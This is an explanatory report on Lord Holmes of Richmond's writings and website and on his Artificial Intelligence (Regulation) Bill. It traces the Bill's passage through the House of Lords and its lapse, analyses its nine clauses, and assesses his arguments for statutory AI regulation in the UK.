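# Lord Holmes of Richmond's website and writings on AI regulation

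## Who is Lord Holmes, what is on his site, and what happened to his Bill?

Chris Holmes, Lord Holmes of Richmond, is a Conservative member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. In November 2023 he introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a proposal for one law covering AI in every part of the British economy. He has argued for it since in debates, in the trade press and on his website, lordchrisholmes.com. The Bill has not become law. It passed the Lords in May 2024 but lapsed within weeks, when Parliament dissolved for a general election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, but it got no further than its formal introduction.

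Holmes became a life peer in September 2013, after careers as a Paralympic swimmer, a commercial solicitor and a director of the London 2012 Games. He has been a Conservative throughout, except between July 2019 and October 2020, when he had no party. Much of his committee work has concerned technology. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page lists committees on digital skills in 2014, artificial intelligence in 2017 and 2018, democracy and digital technologies from 2019, and science and technology from 2021. He has sat on the Communications and Digital Committee since January 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Holmes of Richmond* page. Holmes recalls learning about neural networks with the AI committee at DeepMind's London offices, more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

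Peers declare relevant outside interests when they speak, and Lord Holmes's have changed over the life of the Bill. At its third reading in May 2024, reproduced on the tracking site Parallel Parliament, he named Boston Ltd, a computer hardware supplier. When he reintroduced the Bill in 2025, he named Socially Recruited, which he called "an AI business" in another debate (on Parallel Parliament's *Lord Holmes of Richmond debates involving the Department for Business and Trade* page). In his latest declaration, made in a short debate in June 2026 and archived by Westminster Brief, he said he was an adviser to the Crown Estate (which manages the Crown's land and property), the software services company Endava plc and the law firm Simmons and Simmons LLP. When he declares interests, he refers listeners to the Lords register for full details.

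These roles are relevant to judging his case, but they do not all give him an interest in the same outcome. The Bill would require every business that develops, deploys or uses AI to designate an AI responsible officer, which would be a cost to any technology company. New duties also create work for the lawyers and consultants who help clients meet them.

### The website

Lordchrisholmes.com has a page about Holmes, a blog, a media page and a section of Lords debates. The essays on AI are in the blog, and most date from the Bill's first months. A series of six began in November 2023, when Holmes (2023) explained what he had put in the Bill and why. Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, ran a version of that post. In a post on UK leadership from about March 2024, Holmes called the government's light-touch approach "well intentioned but wrong". The other four cover ethical AI, the second reading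 debate, copyright, and the capability of regulators. The copyright post (Holmes, 2024) includes the full text of clause 5 of the Bill.

Holmes published less often after that. Around the turn of 2025 he posted on copyright again, this time in connection with the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill. In February 2025 he published a report, "AI: 8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate". The eight realities are a voter, a scam victim, a benefit claimant, a job seeker, a teenager, a creative worker, a transplant patient and a teacher. *AI Regulation Report* (Holmes, 2025) gives each of them a chapter and covers the Bill in a ninth. On 3 February 2026 he launched a single-page briefing for parliamentarians, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), with codes to scan for the 2025 report and for the text of the Bill, though the second code leads to the 2023 version.

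The post in which Holmes (2026) describes that launch appears to be the newest AI essay on the blog. Since the first series ended, Holmes has published roughly one or two substantial items on AI a year, usually timed to something happening in Parliament. They repeat one another a good deal. The line "Our data, our decisions, our AI futures" closes the report, the briefing and the launch post, and Holmes used it again in the June 2026 debate. Someone with time for only two pieces could read the November 2023 post for the contents of the Bill and the February 2026 post for his current argument.

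The site's *Lords debates* section includes speeches as recent as 24 July 2026, when Holmes spoke on national sovereignty in digital policy, and a series of amendments to a bill on commercial payments. The media page collects his interviews and podcasts, several of them on the Bill, including a Finextra television interview in June 2024 and a Fortune conference in May 2025. Much of the older material on that page is about financial technology and the Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023, a law he championed.

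Holmes also has a second site, chrisholmes.co.uk. In the podcast *Exploring the UK's proposed Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill with its author*, the law firm Hogan Lovells called this site his website and lordchrisholmes.com his blog, which is roughly how the two differ. chrisholmes.co.uk has standing pages on his policy interests, including a short entry on the Bill and longer ones on blockchain and digital inclusion, and a running archive of his speeches and questions in the Lords. Speeches appear on both sites, so it is the essays that distinguish the blog.

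### The approach he wants to replace

The Bill was a reply to a policy that was eight months old when he introduced it. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of what it meant to do, on the regulation of AI. Ministers promised a framework that, as Computer Weekly's *Lord Holmes* article recalls, they called "agile" and "pro-innovation". They proposed no new regulator and no new Act. Instead they set out five principles and asked the regulators that already existed to interpret and apply them, each in its own field:

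- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress, meaning that a person can challenge a decision and have a wrong one put right.

The scheme is non-statutory, meaning that no Act obliges a regulator to follow the five principles. The white paper also gave regulators no new powers. The Information Commissioner's Office still enforces data protection law, the Financial Conduct Authority still supervises financial firms, and each considers AI when it comes up in that work. If a harm falls between two regulators, or outside the remit of all of them, there is still no regulator responsible for it. In February 2024 ministers wrote to the main regulators asking what they were doing about AI, and by May the government had published the answers online. Ministers also planned a steering committee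 to help the regulators work together.

The government said it "will not rush" to legislate and would act "once understanding of risk has matured". Holmes quoted both phrases in his March 2024 post as evidence of a "wait and see" approach. He accepted the government's five principles, which appear almost word for word in his Bill, but he wanted them in law, with a new body, the AI Authority, to coordinate the regulators and look for gaps. The Labour government elected in July 2024 has kept the basic arrangement, which it describes as regulation at the point of use.

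### How a peer's bill gets through Parliament

Most UK laws start as government bills, and the government controls most of Parliament's time for debating them. A private member's bill comes from a member of either House who is not a minister, and it can be debated only in the time that remains.

Peers usually introduce private members' bills through a ballot at the start of each parliamentary session, which lasts a year or more. Peers entering the ballot must first give officials a complete draft of their bill, according to UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (Starting in the House of Lords)* page. The ballot sets the order in which the first 25 bills come before the House. Afterwards, any peer may introduce a bill on any sitting day, according to the Hansard Society's guide *Private Members' Bills* (2019), but that bill joins the queue behind the others. The Lords generally debate these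 bills on Fridays.

First reading is a formality in which the peer in charge of the bill reads out its long title and the House orders its printing. At second reading, peers debate the general idea. In committee, they can go through the text line by line and amend it, and they can amend it again at report stage. Third reading is their last chance to consider the bill before it goes to the House of Commons, where it goes through the same stages. The bill can receive Royal Assent and become an Act only when both Houses agree on the text.

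Lords private members' bills usually fail in the Commons. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill 2024-26* page describes such bills as "extremely unlikely" to become law, because in practice they must pass their Commons second reading without debate, with no MP objecting. In his first post, Holmes described the chance of his Bill reaching the statute book as "slim but still a chance".

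### The first attempt, 2023 to 2024

UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills ballot 2023* (2023) lists Holmes's Bill sixth in the draw held on 9 November 2023. That place gave the Bill an early date, and Holmes introduced it on 22 November, three weeks after the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

Second reading followed on Friday 22 March 2024. Holmes took the House through the Bill clause by clause and later described the response as a "positive, almost unified, voice". On 24 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* timeline, the House discharged the order of commitment. The Lords do this when nobody has tabled an amendment or wishes to speak in committee, and the Bill then skips the line-by-line stage.

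At third reading, on 10 May, peers made one "privilege amendment", the standard wording that acknowledges the Commons' right to decide on taxing and spending. Lord Leong, for the Labour opposition, welcomed the principles behind the Bill and said a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation". Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister, said the government did not support the Bill. The House still passed it without a division and sent it to the Commons.

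Twelve days later the prime minister called a general election, and Parliament dissolved on 30 May. Unfinished Bills lapse at dissolution, and *The future of UK AI regulation*, by the law firm Kennedys, lists this one among those that did. Holmes wrote in *Proposed AI Bill scuppered by general election* that he had got it "through all House of Lords stages" and that it was "teed up" for the Commons.

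The Bill was further from becoming law than that description of the procedure suggests, though the description is fair. The government of the day opposed it, and a single objection in the Commons could have stopped it. Nobody had tested the drafting either. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2023) page, last updated the day before the dissolution, still lists the version of 22 November 2023 as the current one. Peers had agreed that they liked the idea of the Bill, which is of some use in a campaign, but they had not worked through what its clauses would do.

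### The second attempt, and how things stand

Labour won the election in July 2024, and the new session's ballot took place on 19 July, according to UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills ballot 2024* (2024). Holmes did not reintroduce the Bill until 4 March 2025, which suggests that it came in by the ordinary route, behind the balloted bills. Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords* linked the timing to the government putting AI regulation "very firmly on the back burner" the week before. The transcript of the brief first reading in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) consists of his declaration of interests and a sentence ordering the Bill's printing.

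Tom Whittaker, of the law firm Burges Salmon, confirmed in *AI Regulations for the UK?* that the Bill's text "remains the same" as in November 2023. In the magazine column *Our data, our decisions, our AI future*, Holmes wrote that a need already pressing in 2023 was now "well past urgent". This time the Bill did not get a second reading. Holmes instead asked ministers in July and November 2025 when they would consult on AI legislation. In November he also asked when a government bill would appear, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate* (2025).

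A new session of Parliament opened on 13 May 2026, and the King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme, contained no AI bill. The 2025 Bill almost certainly lapsed with the change of session. An unfinished bill lapses when a session ends unless Parliament agrees to carry it over. UK Parliament lists carry-over motions in both Houses for a different bill in April 2026, but its *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) record shows no activity after 5 March 2025. The record also shows the Bill as neither withdrawn nor defeated, as with any bill that runs out of time. That may be why some trackers are out of date, such as Parallel Parliament, which in June 2026 still listed the Bill as "currently before Parliament".

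Holmes does not appear to have introduced a third version. He has gone back to amending other people's bills, as he did before he had his own. The AI responsible officer grew out of amendments he had proposed to what became the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. In March 2024 he wrote that "tinkering" with two government bills then before the Lords was no way to respond to AI. Westminster Brief's *Lord Holmes of Richmond* archive shows that on 6 July 2026 he was moving what he called the "latest round" of AI and technology amendments to a new Financial Services and Markets Bill.

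In October 2026, the government also tabled a clause to its existing Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

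## What would the Bill do, clause by clause?

The Bill has nine clauses and fits on five pages. Most of the clauses either require a minister, the Secretary of State, to write detailed rules later or give tasks to a body that does not yet exist, so very little would change for most businesses on the day it became law.

The UK Parliament's text of the 2023 Bill and the copy at the end of Holmes's 2025 report have the same numbered clauses. The version he introduced in March 2025 appears to differ only in the year in its title. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 including establishment of AI Authority* (2025), an entry on a site that tracks digital policy, describes the same Authority and the same duties for AI officers.

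### The AI Authority

Clause 1 would require the Secretary of State to create the AI Authority, but sets no deadline. The Authority would have eleven functions, which fall into five groups:

- coordinating regulators: making sure that "relevant regulators" take account of AI, aligning their approaches, finding gaps in their responsibilities and promoting compatibility with other countries' rules;
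- reviewing the law: coordinating a review of existing legislation, such as product safety and consumer protection, and evaluating how well the whole framework works;
- monitoring risk: assessing risks from AI across the economy and watching for new trends in the technology;
- supporting innovation: backing testbeds and sandboxes, and educating businesses and the public;
- accrediting independent AI auditors.

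The Authority would coordinate the existing regulators, which would go on enforcing their own laws. Holmes wrote in November 2023 that he did not want an "outsized, do-it-all, regulator". At second reading, he said the Authority would not be much bigger in scope than the unit the government was already planning inside its technology department (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024). But the law firm Haynes Boone, in *Private Members' Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords*, describes the Authority as "the new AI regulator" that the white paper had deliberately left out.

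The text mostly supports Holmes. Clause 1 does not let the Authority investigate or fine companies, or give orders to other regulators. The Authority may have too little power even for its first task, since it must "ensure" that regulators take account of AI but has no stated means of making them do so. It would mostly deal with companies by consulting them, educating them and helping them test products. Its more supervisory jobs would be accrediting auditors and, under clause 5, receiving records of training data.

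Lord Ranger, a Conservative, welcomed the debate but doubted that a single authority could manage AI. He thought the list of functions was too ambitious and said the Authority would need "vast cross-cutting capability and resources". The Bill has no provisions on the Authority's budget, staff or board, so it is hard to tell whether the Authority could do the work.

The Bill also does not define "relevant regulators". When Lord Davies of Brixton asked about this, Holmes admitted that the word "relevant" was doing "some quite heavy lifting". He meant all the economic regulators, and any other regulator in a sector where people develop or use AI, which is now nearly every sector. Lord Young had searched the government's white paper for a list of Britain's regulators and found none. Young wanted Parliament to keep the search for gaps even if it dropped the rest of the Bill.

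After consulting whomever they thought appropriate, ministers could rewrite the Authority's functions, the principles in clause 2 and the description of a sandbox in clause 3. They could also dissolve the Authority. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks whether bills give ministers too much power, drew peers' attention to these "wide powers to rewrite significant parts of the Bill" in its *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (2023). It acknowledged that peers draft bills like this one without the help of government lawyers.

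Both Houses would have to approve any change to the AI Authority's functions, but it is less clear whether they would have to approve its dissolution. Under the Bill, a minister "may by regulations amend the functions" and "may dissolve the AI Authority", which could mean that a minister could abolish the body without regulations, and therefore without a vote.

### Fourteen principles and who must follow them

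The first five principles in clause 2 come from the white paper. Three more concern businesses, which should be transparent about their AI, test it thoroughly and obey the law. Another five concern AI itself, which should comply with equalities legislation, be inclusive by design, avoid unlawful discrimination, meet the needs of poorer, older and disabled people, and produce data that others can find and reuse.

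The last principle is that any burden on a person or activity should be proportionate to its benefits, taking into account the type of product, the risk to consumers and others, the cost of compliance and the effect on Britain's international competitiveness.

The Authority must "have regard to" all fourteen, which means taking them into account but not necessarily achieving them. No one else has that duty. The law firm Clyde & Co's bulletin *The relaunched UK AI Regulation Bill* (2025) describes businesses as adhering to the five white paper principles, but clause 2 does not oblige them to. Holmes's 2025 report lists "a duty not to discriminate" among the things that the clause would put on a statutory basis. Employers already have that duty under the Equality Act 2010, and clause 2 would only remind the Authority of it.

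The government of the day expected to go further than Holmes in regulators' duties. Viscount Camrose, the minister, told peers he expected the regulators themselves to come under a statutory duty to have due regard to the white paper's principles, after a trial period without one.

Two supporters of the Bill wanted a different list. Baroness Kidron proposed adding children's rights and employment rights, including protection for people managed by AI. Baroness Moyo worried that the Authority would treat innovation as "a distant or secondary objective". Her worry is reasonable, because a duty only to have regard to the principles does not establish which should prevail when two conflict.

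### Sandboxes

Clause 3 would have the Authority and the relevant regulators set up regulatory sandboxes, in which firms could test new products on real consumers, on a small scale and with a clear objective. Regulators would help the firms choose suitable consumer protections. Holmes took the idea from Britain's 2016 sandbox for financial technology, which he said more than 50 jurisdictions had copied.

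The definition still reads like one for finance. It covers "authorised firms", firms that need authorisation, and technology companies that work with firms "doing regulated activities". This suits a bank, which needs permission to operate, but it is unclear how a company selling software to schools or employers would qualify. The clause also contains no power to relax a rule during a test, and a firm that wants to test a regulated activity must first get the usual authorisation or registration.

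Sandboxes are the part of the Bill closest to government policy. Camrose called them crucial in 2024, and in June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the planned regulating for growth Bill would create "cross-economy sandboxing powers", according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

### AI responsible officers

Under clause 4, the Secretary of State would have to make regulations requiring "any business which develops, deploys or uses AI" to designate an AI officer. The officer would have to ensure that the business used AI in a safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory way and, "so far as reasonably practicable", that the data it used in AI was unbiased. Only the duty about data has that qualification. Taken literally, the other duty requires the officer to succeed, and regulations could set penalties for failure.

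The clause has no threshold for size or risk, so a hairdresser whose booking software predicts which clients will miss appointments would probably need an officer. A government department probably would not, because the Bill does not define "business" and a department is not one in the ordinary sense. Holmes's 2025 report points to a separate private member's bill from Lord Clement-Jones for automated decisions in the public sector.

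Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, said the AI officer requirement could be a "significant change for UK businesses". Ropes & Gray's *Will the AI Officer See You Now?* argued that no single person should be responsible for a company's AI, because the work needs people from compliance, technology, product, human resources and legal teams. Camrose thought it was too soon to require officers even at the companies with the most capable models, and said the duty could be disproportionate for most uses of AI.

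Holmes answered the point about cost at second reading. He said the officer was "not a person but a role" and that a start-up would not need to employ somebody full-time to fill it. He again described the role as proportionate in *Amendment 111ZA*, a later speech on the Employment Rights Bill.

An existing manager could take on the role at little cost if the regulations were modest, but the Bill does not guarantee that they would be. The proportionality principle binds the Authority, but a minister would write the regulations and would only have to consult the Authority and others first. The minister also probably could not exempt small firms, because clause 4 lacks the wording in clause 5 that allows regulations to "make different provision for different cases".

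Clause 4 would also amend the Companies Act 2006 to require a company's annual strategic report to cover its use of AI and give the name and activities of its AI officer. An analysis on the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's blog Data Protection Report, *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2023), points out that this requirement would apply only to listed companies.

### Training data, labels and audits

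Clause 5 has the Bill's most demanding rules, though again a minister would have to put them into regulations. Anyone involved in training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property used. They would also have to assure the Authority that they had informed consent for all of it and had complied with copyright law. Anyone supplying a product or service involving AI would have to give customers "clear and unambiguous health warnings", labelling and a chance to refuse consent in advance. Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to let accredited auditors examine its processes and systems.

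A drafting slip puts the rules on labels and audits in a list that begins "any person involved in training AI must", although they are addressed to suppliers and to businesses in general. The intention is clear enough, and a line-by-line committee stage would probably have corrected the mistake.

The Bill weakens its consent rule by letting regulations treat consent as implied unless the owner of a work opts out. A minister could therefore use the clause to set up an opt-out system, which creators fought when the government proposed one a year later. The clause does not mention payment, although Holmes told peers that technology companies were taking creative work without consent or payment and that "this Bill will change that". Lord Freyberg, who spoke for visual artists, welcomed the consent rule but said they would have liked a specific obligation to pay them. Under the Bill, owners would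 have to negotiate any payment in return for their consent.

The training records would go to the Authority, and the clause does not require it to publish them, so a photographer might not be able to find out whether a developer had used her pictures.

Labelling drew the most practical objections. Norton Rose Fulbright's lawyers wrote that parts of clause 5, such as asking users to consent to the use of AI, "do not make commercial sense". Lord Ranger objected to the phrase "health warnings", which he thought would not help build trust in the technology. Camrose said that no labelling technology had yet proved workable at scale. Holmes replied that AI could itself do much of the labelling and record-keeping.

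### Public engagement, definitions and penalties

Clause 6 would require the Authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement on the opportunities and risks of AI, and to consult the public on how best to do it. The Authority would not have to act on what it heard. Holmes called the clause "probably the most important clause in the Bill", because he thinks people will not trust AI unless they have a say in it. He cited Taiwan's Alignment Assemblies, a form of public consultation, as a model.

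Clause 7 defines AI as technology that enables people to program or train a device or software to perceive environments through data, interpret data by automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all with a view to a specific objective. The definition expressly includes generative AI.

Holmes said he had drawn the definition "deliberately broadly" and expected debate on it. Data Protection Report said it might cover sophisticated software for automating office routines, even if the software makes no autonomous decisions. Technology's Legal Edge noted that the definition differs from the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose wording many governments had drawn on. A company working in several countries would therefore have another definition to check.

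Clause 8 lets regulations create offences and impose fees, penalties and fines. It does not specify the offences, cap the fines or name a body to enforce them. Both Houses would have to approve any regulations that used these powers, and any made under clauses 1 and 2. Other regulations would stand unless either House voted to annul them. A minister could therefore require every business to appoint an AI officer without a vote in Parliament, as long as the regulations carried no penalty or fee.

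If regulations applied to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, ministers would also have to lay them before the legislature there. The clause does not require that legislature to approve them, although Holmes told peers that they would have to "go through" the devolved legislatures.

Under clause 9, the Act would cover the whole United Kingdom and come into force on the day it passed. The Secretary of State would then have to set up the Authority, and listed companies would have to start reporting on AI, although none would yet have an officer to name. Clauses 2, 3 and 6 would have no practical effect until the Authority existed. The rules on officers, training data, labels and audits would take longer, because the Secretary of State must consult the Authority before making them.

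### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a firm with 40 employees buys a tool that ranks CVs, then rejects an applicant the tool ranked low. The supplier built the tool on a language model that another company, the developer, trained. Once all the regulations were in force, the Bill would require the following.

| Who | What they would have to do |
|---|---|
| The firm | Designate an AI officer to ensure that it uses the tool safely and without discrimination; let accredited auditors examine its systems |
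| The supplier | Give the firm warnings, labelling and a chance to refuse consent; designate its own AI officer; allow audits |
| The developer | Give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property used in training; assure it of consent and copyright compliance; designate an AI officer; allow audits |
| The Authority | Receive the developer's record; accredit the auditors; look for gaps in the regulation of recruitment |

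The firm could probably give the officer's job to whoever runs its hiring. It is not a listed company, so it would not have to add anything to an annual report. But if the supplier adjusted the tool using the firm's past hiring decisions, both might count as "involved in training AI", and the firm would then also have to send records to the Authority.

None of these duties is owed to the applicant. The labels are for "customers", and the supplier's customer is the firm. At second reading Holmes said that anybody "subject to" a service involving AI would see a label, but clause 5 does not require this. The applicant might never learn that software had ranked the CV. This is a serious weakness, because a job seeker harmed by an AI decision was one of Holmes's main examples when he presented the Bill.

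An applicant who did suspect the tool would have no right under the Bill to complain to the Authority, demand an explanation or claim compensation. "Contestability and redress" is only one of the principles the Authority must have regard to. The applicant would have to rely on existing law, and might have a claim under the Equality Act if the tool discriminated on grounds such as sex or race. Data protection law also has rules on automated decisions, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revised, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK*. How much those rules helped would depend partly on whether a person at the firm was meaningfully involved in the rejection.

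In the Employment Rights Bill debate, Holmes said that an applicant in this position would have "no redress and no competent authority" to go to. That is too strong, since his own 2025 report mentions claims under the Equality Act and the Information Commissioner's work on recruitment tools. His better point is that recruitment has no regulator of its own and that applicants often do not know AI was involved. The Authority would be well placed to identify that gap, but the Bill does not say who it should report gaps to or require anyone to fill them.

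### Testing and stopping AI models

The Bill does even less about frontier AI. Under clause 2, businesses "should" test their AI thoroughly, but no clause would make a developer submit a model for testing before release. Developers would not need a licence, and neither the Authority nor a minister could block a dangerous model or order its withdrawal. The Bill also has no register of models and training runs above certain thresholds, though Lord Fairfax, who strongly supported the Bill, quoted a call by leading Western and Chinese scientists for governments to keep one.

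Audits are the closest thing in the Bill to a check on these models, but clause 5 does not specify how often they should happen, what standard auditors should apply or what should happen when a company falls short. Clyde & Co judged the Bill "decidedly light touch" beside the European Union's AI Act. The contrast is greater with the *UK ASI Security Bill*, a draft by the campaign group ControlAI that aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to restrict or, where appropriate, prohibit its precursors. Under Holmes's Bill, a minister could add model testing to the Authority's functions, but developers would still have no duty to hand over their models.

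## How does Holmes argue that the UK needs an AI law?

Holmes made his fullest case for the Bill when he opened its second reading debate on 22 March 2024. He gave peers three reasons to legislate, which he called social, democratic and economic. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024) has the whole speech.

The social reason was mostly a list of benefits, such as education tailored to each pupil, better healthcare and progress towards net zero. For the democratic reason, Holmes pointed out that 40% of the world's democracies were holding elections that year, amid deepfakes and misinformation. The economic reason was growth. He cited a PwC forecast that AI would add 14%, or $15.7 trillion, to global GDP by 2030, and an Alan Turing Institute report that 84% of government services could benefit from AI automation. (Holmes (2024), in *UK AI regulation*,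 a version of the speech for the news site Finextra, gives the PwC sum in pounds, which is a mistake.)

Benefits and growth are reasons to want AI, so an opponent of the Bill could accept all of these figures. PwC's forecast covers gains worldwide and does not show that a new law would raise Britain's share. Holmes connects these gains to the need for a law by arguing that people who distrust AI will avoid it and that investors hold back when they do not know what the rules will be. He told Computer Weekly that without proper public engagement people would be unlikely to get the benefits of AI and "extremely likely to suffer the burdens".

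### Regulation as a help to innovation

Holmes wants what he calls "right-size regulation". He rejects the idea that a country must choose between heavy rules and leaving developers alone. Hogg (2025), in *'Complete nonsense' to choose between AI innovation and regulation*, reports that Holmes called that choice "complete nonsense" at a conference in May 2025. Holmes calls the case for leaving developers alone "frontierist". He says that in every period of invention, some people have claimed that their work is too new for the ordinary rules.

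Holmes's main precedent is the 2016 sandbox for financial technology. It is good evidence that close supervision need not drive new firms away, but weaker evidence for a new Act, because the Financial Conduct Authority set up the sandbox with powers it already had. Holmes also cites the Electronic Trade Documents Act as proof that Parliament knows how to legislate for new technology. But that Act only settled whether electronic trade documents could have the same legal force as paper ones, and a law on AI in every industry is much harder to write.

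Holmes thinks the common law gives Britain an advantage, because Parliament could enact principles and let the courts develop them case by case, whereas the EU's AI Act runs to 892 pages. Verdict's *A small, perfectly formed UK AI authority* quotes him as saying in June 2025 that generative AI had "T-boned" the EU's law while it was going through. That is a fair warning about detailed rules, but the Bill's principles would bring few cases to court. They bind only the AI Authority and nobody could sue a company for breaching them, so ministers rather than judges would do most of the adapting.

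At third reading, Holmes added that without a British law, businesses looking for "a life raft" would align with the EU's Act. Companies that sell in the EU have to follow that Act whatever Parliament does, so this argument applies mainly to companies that sell only in the UK.

His reply to "wait and see" is stronger. He asked peers what they would know in 12 months about consumer protection, intellectual property or labelling that they did not know already. In his post on UK leadership, Holmes asked whether the public was comfortable letting the risks "mature" before it had any protection. The government had no obvious answer for harms that people could already see, such as unexplained rejections by recruitment software. The question is less persuasive for the most capable models, whose abilities were changing every year.

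### Consent and payment for creators

Holmes is most insistent about copyright. He wants developers to ask permission before they train AI on creative work, and to pay for it. While consulting on clause 5, he met 25 organisations from music, publishing, film, photography and other creative industries. He reports that they complained that developers took work without permission or payment, did not disclose what they had taken and ignored requests to stop. The organisations were not against AI, and some picture libraries were already licensing images to AI developers, though not to the companies behind large language models.

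He also argues that if developers have trained a tool on work they had no right to use, its customers cannot be sure whether they are liable too, and some will put off using it. This should interest businesses with no stake in the arts, and it is probably the best link between his position on copyright and his claim that regulation helps innovation.

In December 2024 Holmes supported amendments to the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill from Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, that would have made existing copyright law easier to enforce against AI developers. He also proposed his own amendment, which would have banned the use of a person's image, likeness or personality to train AI without express consent. He said it is hard to remove a face or voice from a model afterwards: "once in, forever in". The amendment was stricter than his own Bill, which would let ministers treat silence as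 consent.

The campaign did not change the law. The government's bill went back and forth between the two Houses six times and passed in June 2025 without any substantive rules on AI and copyright, according to Matheson's *UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill Passes the Lords Despite AI Concerns*.

### Eight people

In his 2025 report, Holmes makes the case through eight individuals, whom he describes as archetypes "drawn from real situations". For each one, he puts the reader in the situation (you are a headteacher short of staff; your sister needs a new liver), then gives about a page of evidence and a list of clauses that "could address these issues".

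| Person | Some of the evidence Holmes cites | Clauses he names |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | 16 viral cases of AI misinformation in the UK, with no meaningful effect on election results | 1, 2, 6 |
| Scam victim | A 2019 fraud on an energy firm using a cloned voice; $1.03 trillion lost to scams worldwide in a year | 1, 5, 6 |
| Benefit claimant | 200,000 housing benefit claimants wrongly flagged for possible fraud or error | 2 |
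| Job seeker | A recruitment tool, dropped by Amazon in 2018, that marked down CVs mentioning "women's" activities | 1, 2, 4 |
| Teenager | A US lawsuit alleging that a Character.ai chatbot encouraged a 14-year-old to kill himself | 2, 6 |
| Creative worker | A survey of authors: 7% had given permission for AI use of their work, and 92% wanted compensation for past use | 5 |
| Transplant patient | A score for allocating livers that predicts survival over only five years | 2, 6 |
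| Teacher | A government call for evidence in which respondents wanted training, guidance and regulation on data protection | 1, 5, 6 |

The format makes an abstract policy easy to picture, but it cannot show how common each problem is, and readers can't check the stories because none of the eight is an identifiable person. Holmes does hedge some of his claims. He writes that the claimant's payments stopped "potentially" because of an algorithm, and the job seeker only fears that the software discriminates.

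The voter's case is weaker than it was in the 2024 speech, when Holmes spoke of a "high-threat environment" for democracy. To his credit, he starts the 2025 chapter by citing research which concluded that AI had not meaningfully affected election results. He argues instead that misinformation confuses voters and erodes their trust. The polling he cites is about people's fears, such as the 58% who were concerned about deepfakes. He also criticises Meta for ending fact-checking, but the Bill does not cover how social media companies moderate posts.

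The large totals in the chapter on scams cover all fraud, whether or not it used AI. The Bill's labelling rule would not help much, because a criminal imitating someone's boss would not label the call.

Five of the eight cases rely on clause 2, which sets out principles that only the Authority would have to consider, and five rely on clause 6, which is about consulting the public. The cases of the teenager and the transplant patient rely on no other clauses. Three cases show how much difference the clauses might make.

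The benefit claimant has lost Universal Credit and cannot find out why. Holmes cites reports of people whose payments stopped indefinitely without explanation. He adds that the Department for Work and Pensions had tested its systems for unfair outcomes on only three characteristics: age, gender and pregnancy. The figure of 200,000 comes from the campaign group Big Brother Watch. It is serious evidence that a bad tool led to needless investigations of thousands of households a month, but it concerns a different benefit, and being investigated does not necessarily mean having payments suspended.

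Clause 2, the only clause Holmes names here, would not get the claimant's money back. The department would have no duty to follow the principles, and the rules on AI officers and audits apply to businesses. The Authority might notice that claimants had no good way to challenge these decisions, and might tell ministers, who run the department. Lord Clement-Jones's bill on the public sector is much closer to what the claimant needs.

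The Bill would do more for the creative worker, a photographer who can no longer make a living. If ministers chose an opt-in rule under clause 5, a photographer could refuse to let developers train future models on their pictures, or ask for a fee. The Bill does not say whether the rule would cover models already trained, and 92% of the authors in Holmes's survey wanted compensation for past use. The clause also could not protect the photographer from competition by a model trained entirely on licensed pictures.

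Holmes also says incorrectly in this chapter that the Data (Use and Access) Bill introduced an opt-out system for copyright. The opt-out was in a separate government consultation, as he had explained in his December 2024 post.

The transplant patient is a young woman who has waited 25 months for a liver. Since 2018 the National Liver Offering Scheme has used a Transplant Benefit Score, which combines a patient's need with a prediction of survival after the operation. The prediction stops at five years because the designers had no reliable data beyond that. If a young patient might live for another 40 years, the score doesn't count the last 35. Holmes also reports preliminary evidence that the scheme is meeting its aims to reduce deaths on the waiting list and increase the years of life gained, so a change that helped this patient could harm somebody else.

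Clauses 2 and 6 would not change the score. The Bill might not cover it, because a statistical formula for predicting survival may not meet clause 7's definition of AI. Holmes writes that the score would "certainly" come within the public engagement programme. Public debate would be valuable because choosing between need and benefit is a moral decision, but the NHS could hold that debate and change the formula without an AI law.

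### The charge against separate regulators

In February 2026 Holmes described the problems he sees in leaving each regulator to handle AI in its own field. He argues that some regulators lack expertise in AI, and that some uses of AI have no competent regulator. Because the government's principles are voluntary, companies can ignore them. People harmed by a decision have few clear ways to get an explanation or challenge it, and sometimes none. Holmes's *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* also lists four areas where the government has indicated that it may need new laws: frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and the AI growth lab, a planned scheme for testing AI products.

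He treats that list as an admission that Britain needs an AI bill, but it could equally lead to four narrow ones. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, gave the best reply to that objection at the briefing's launch, when she said that wait-and-see turns into "whack-a-mole". A law for each problem will always come after the problem, whereas a standing body could look for the next one.

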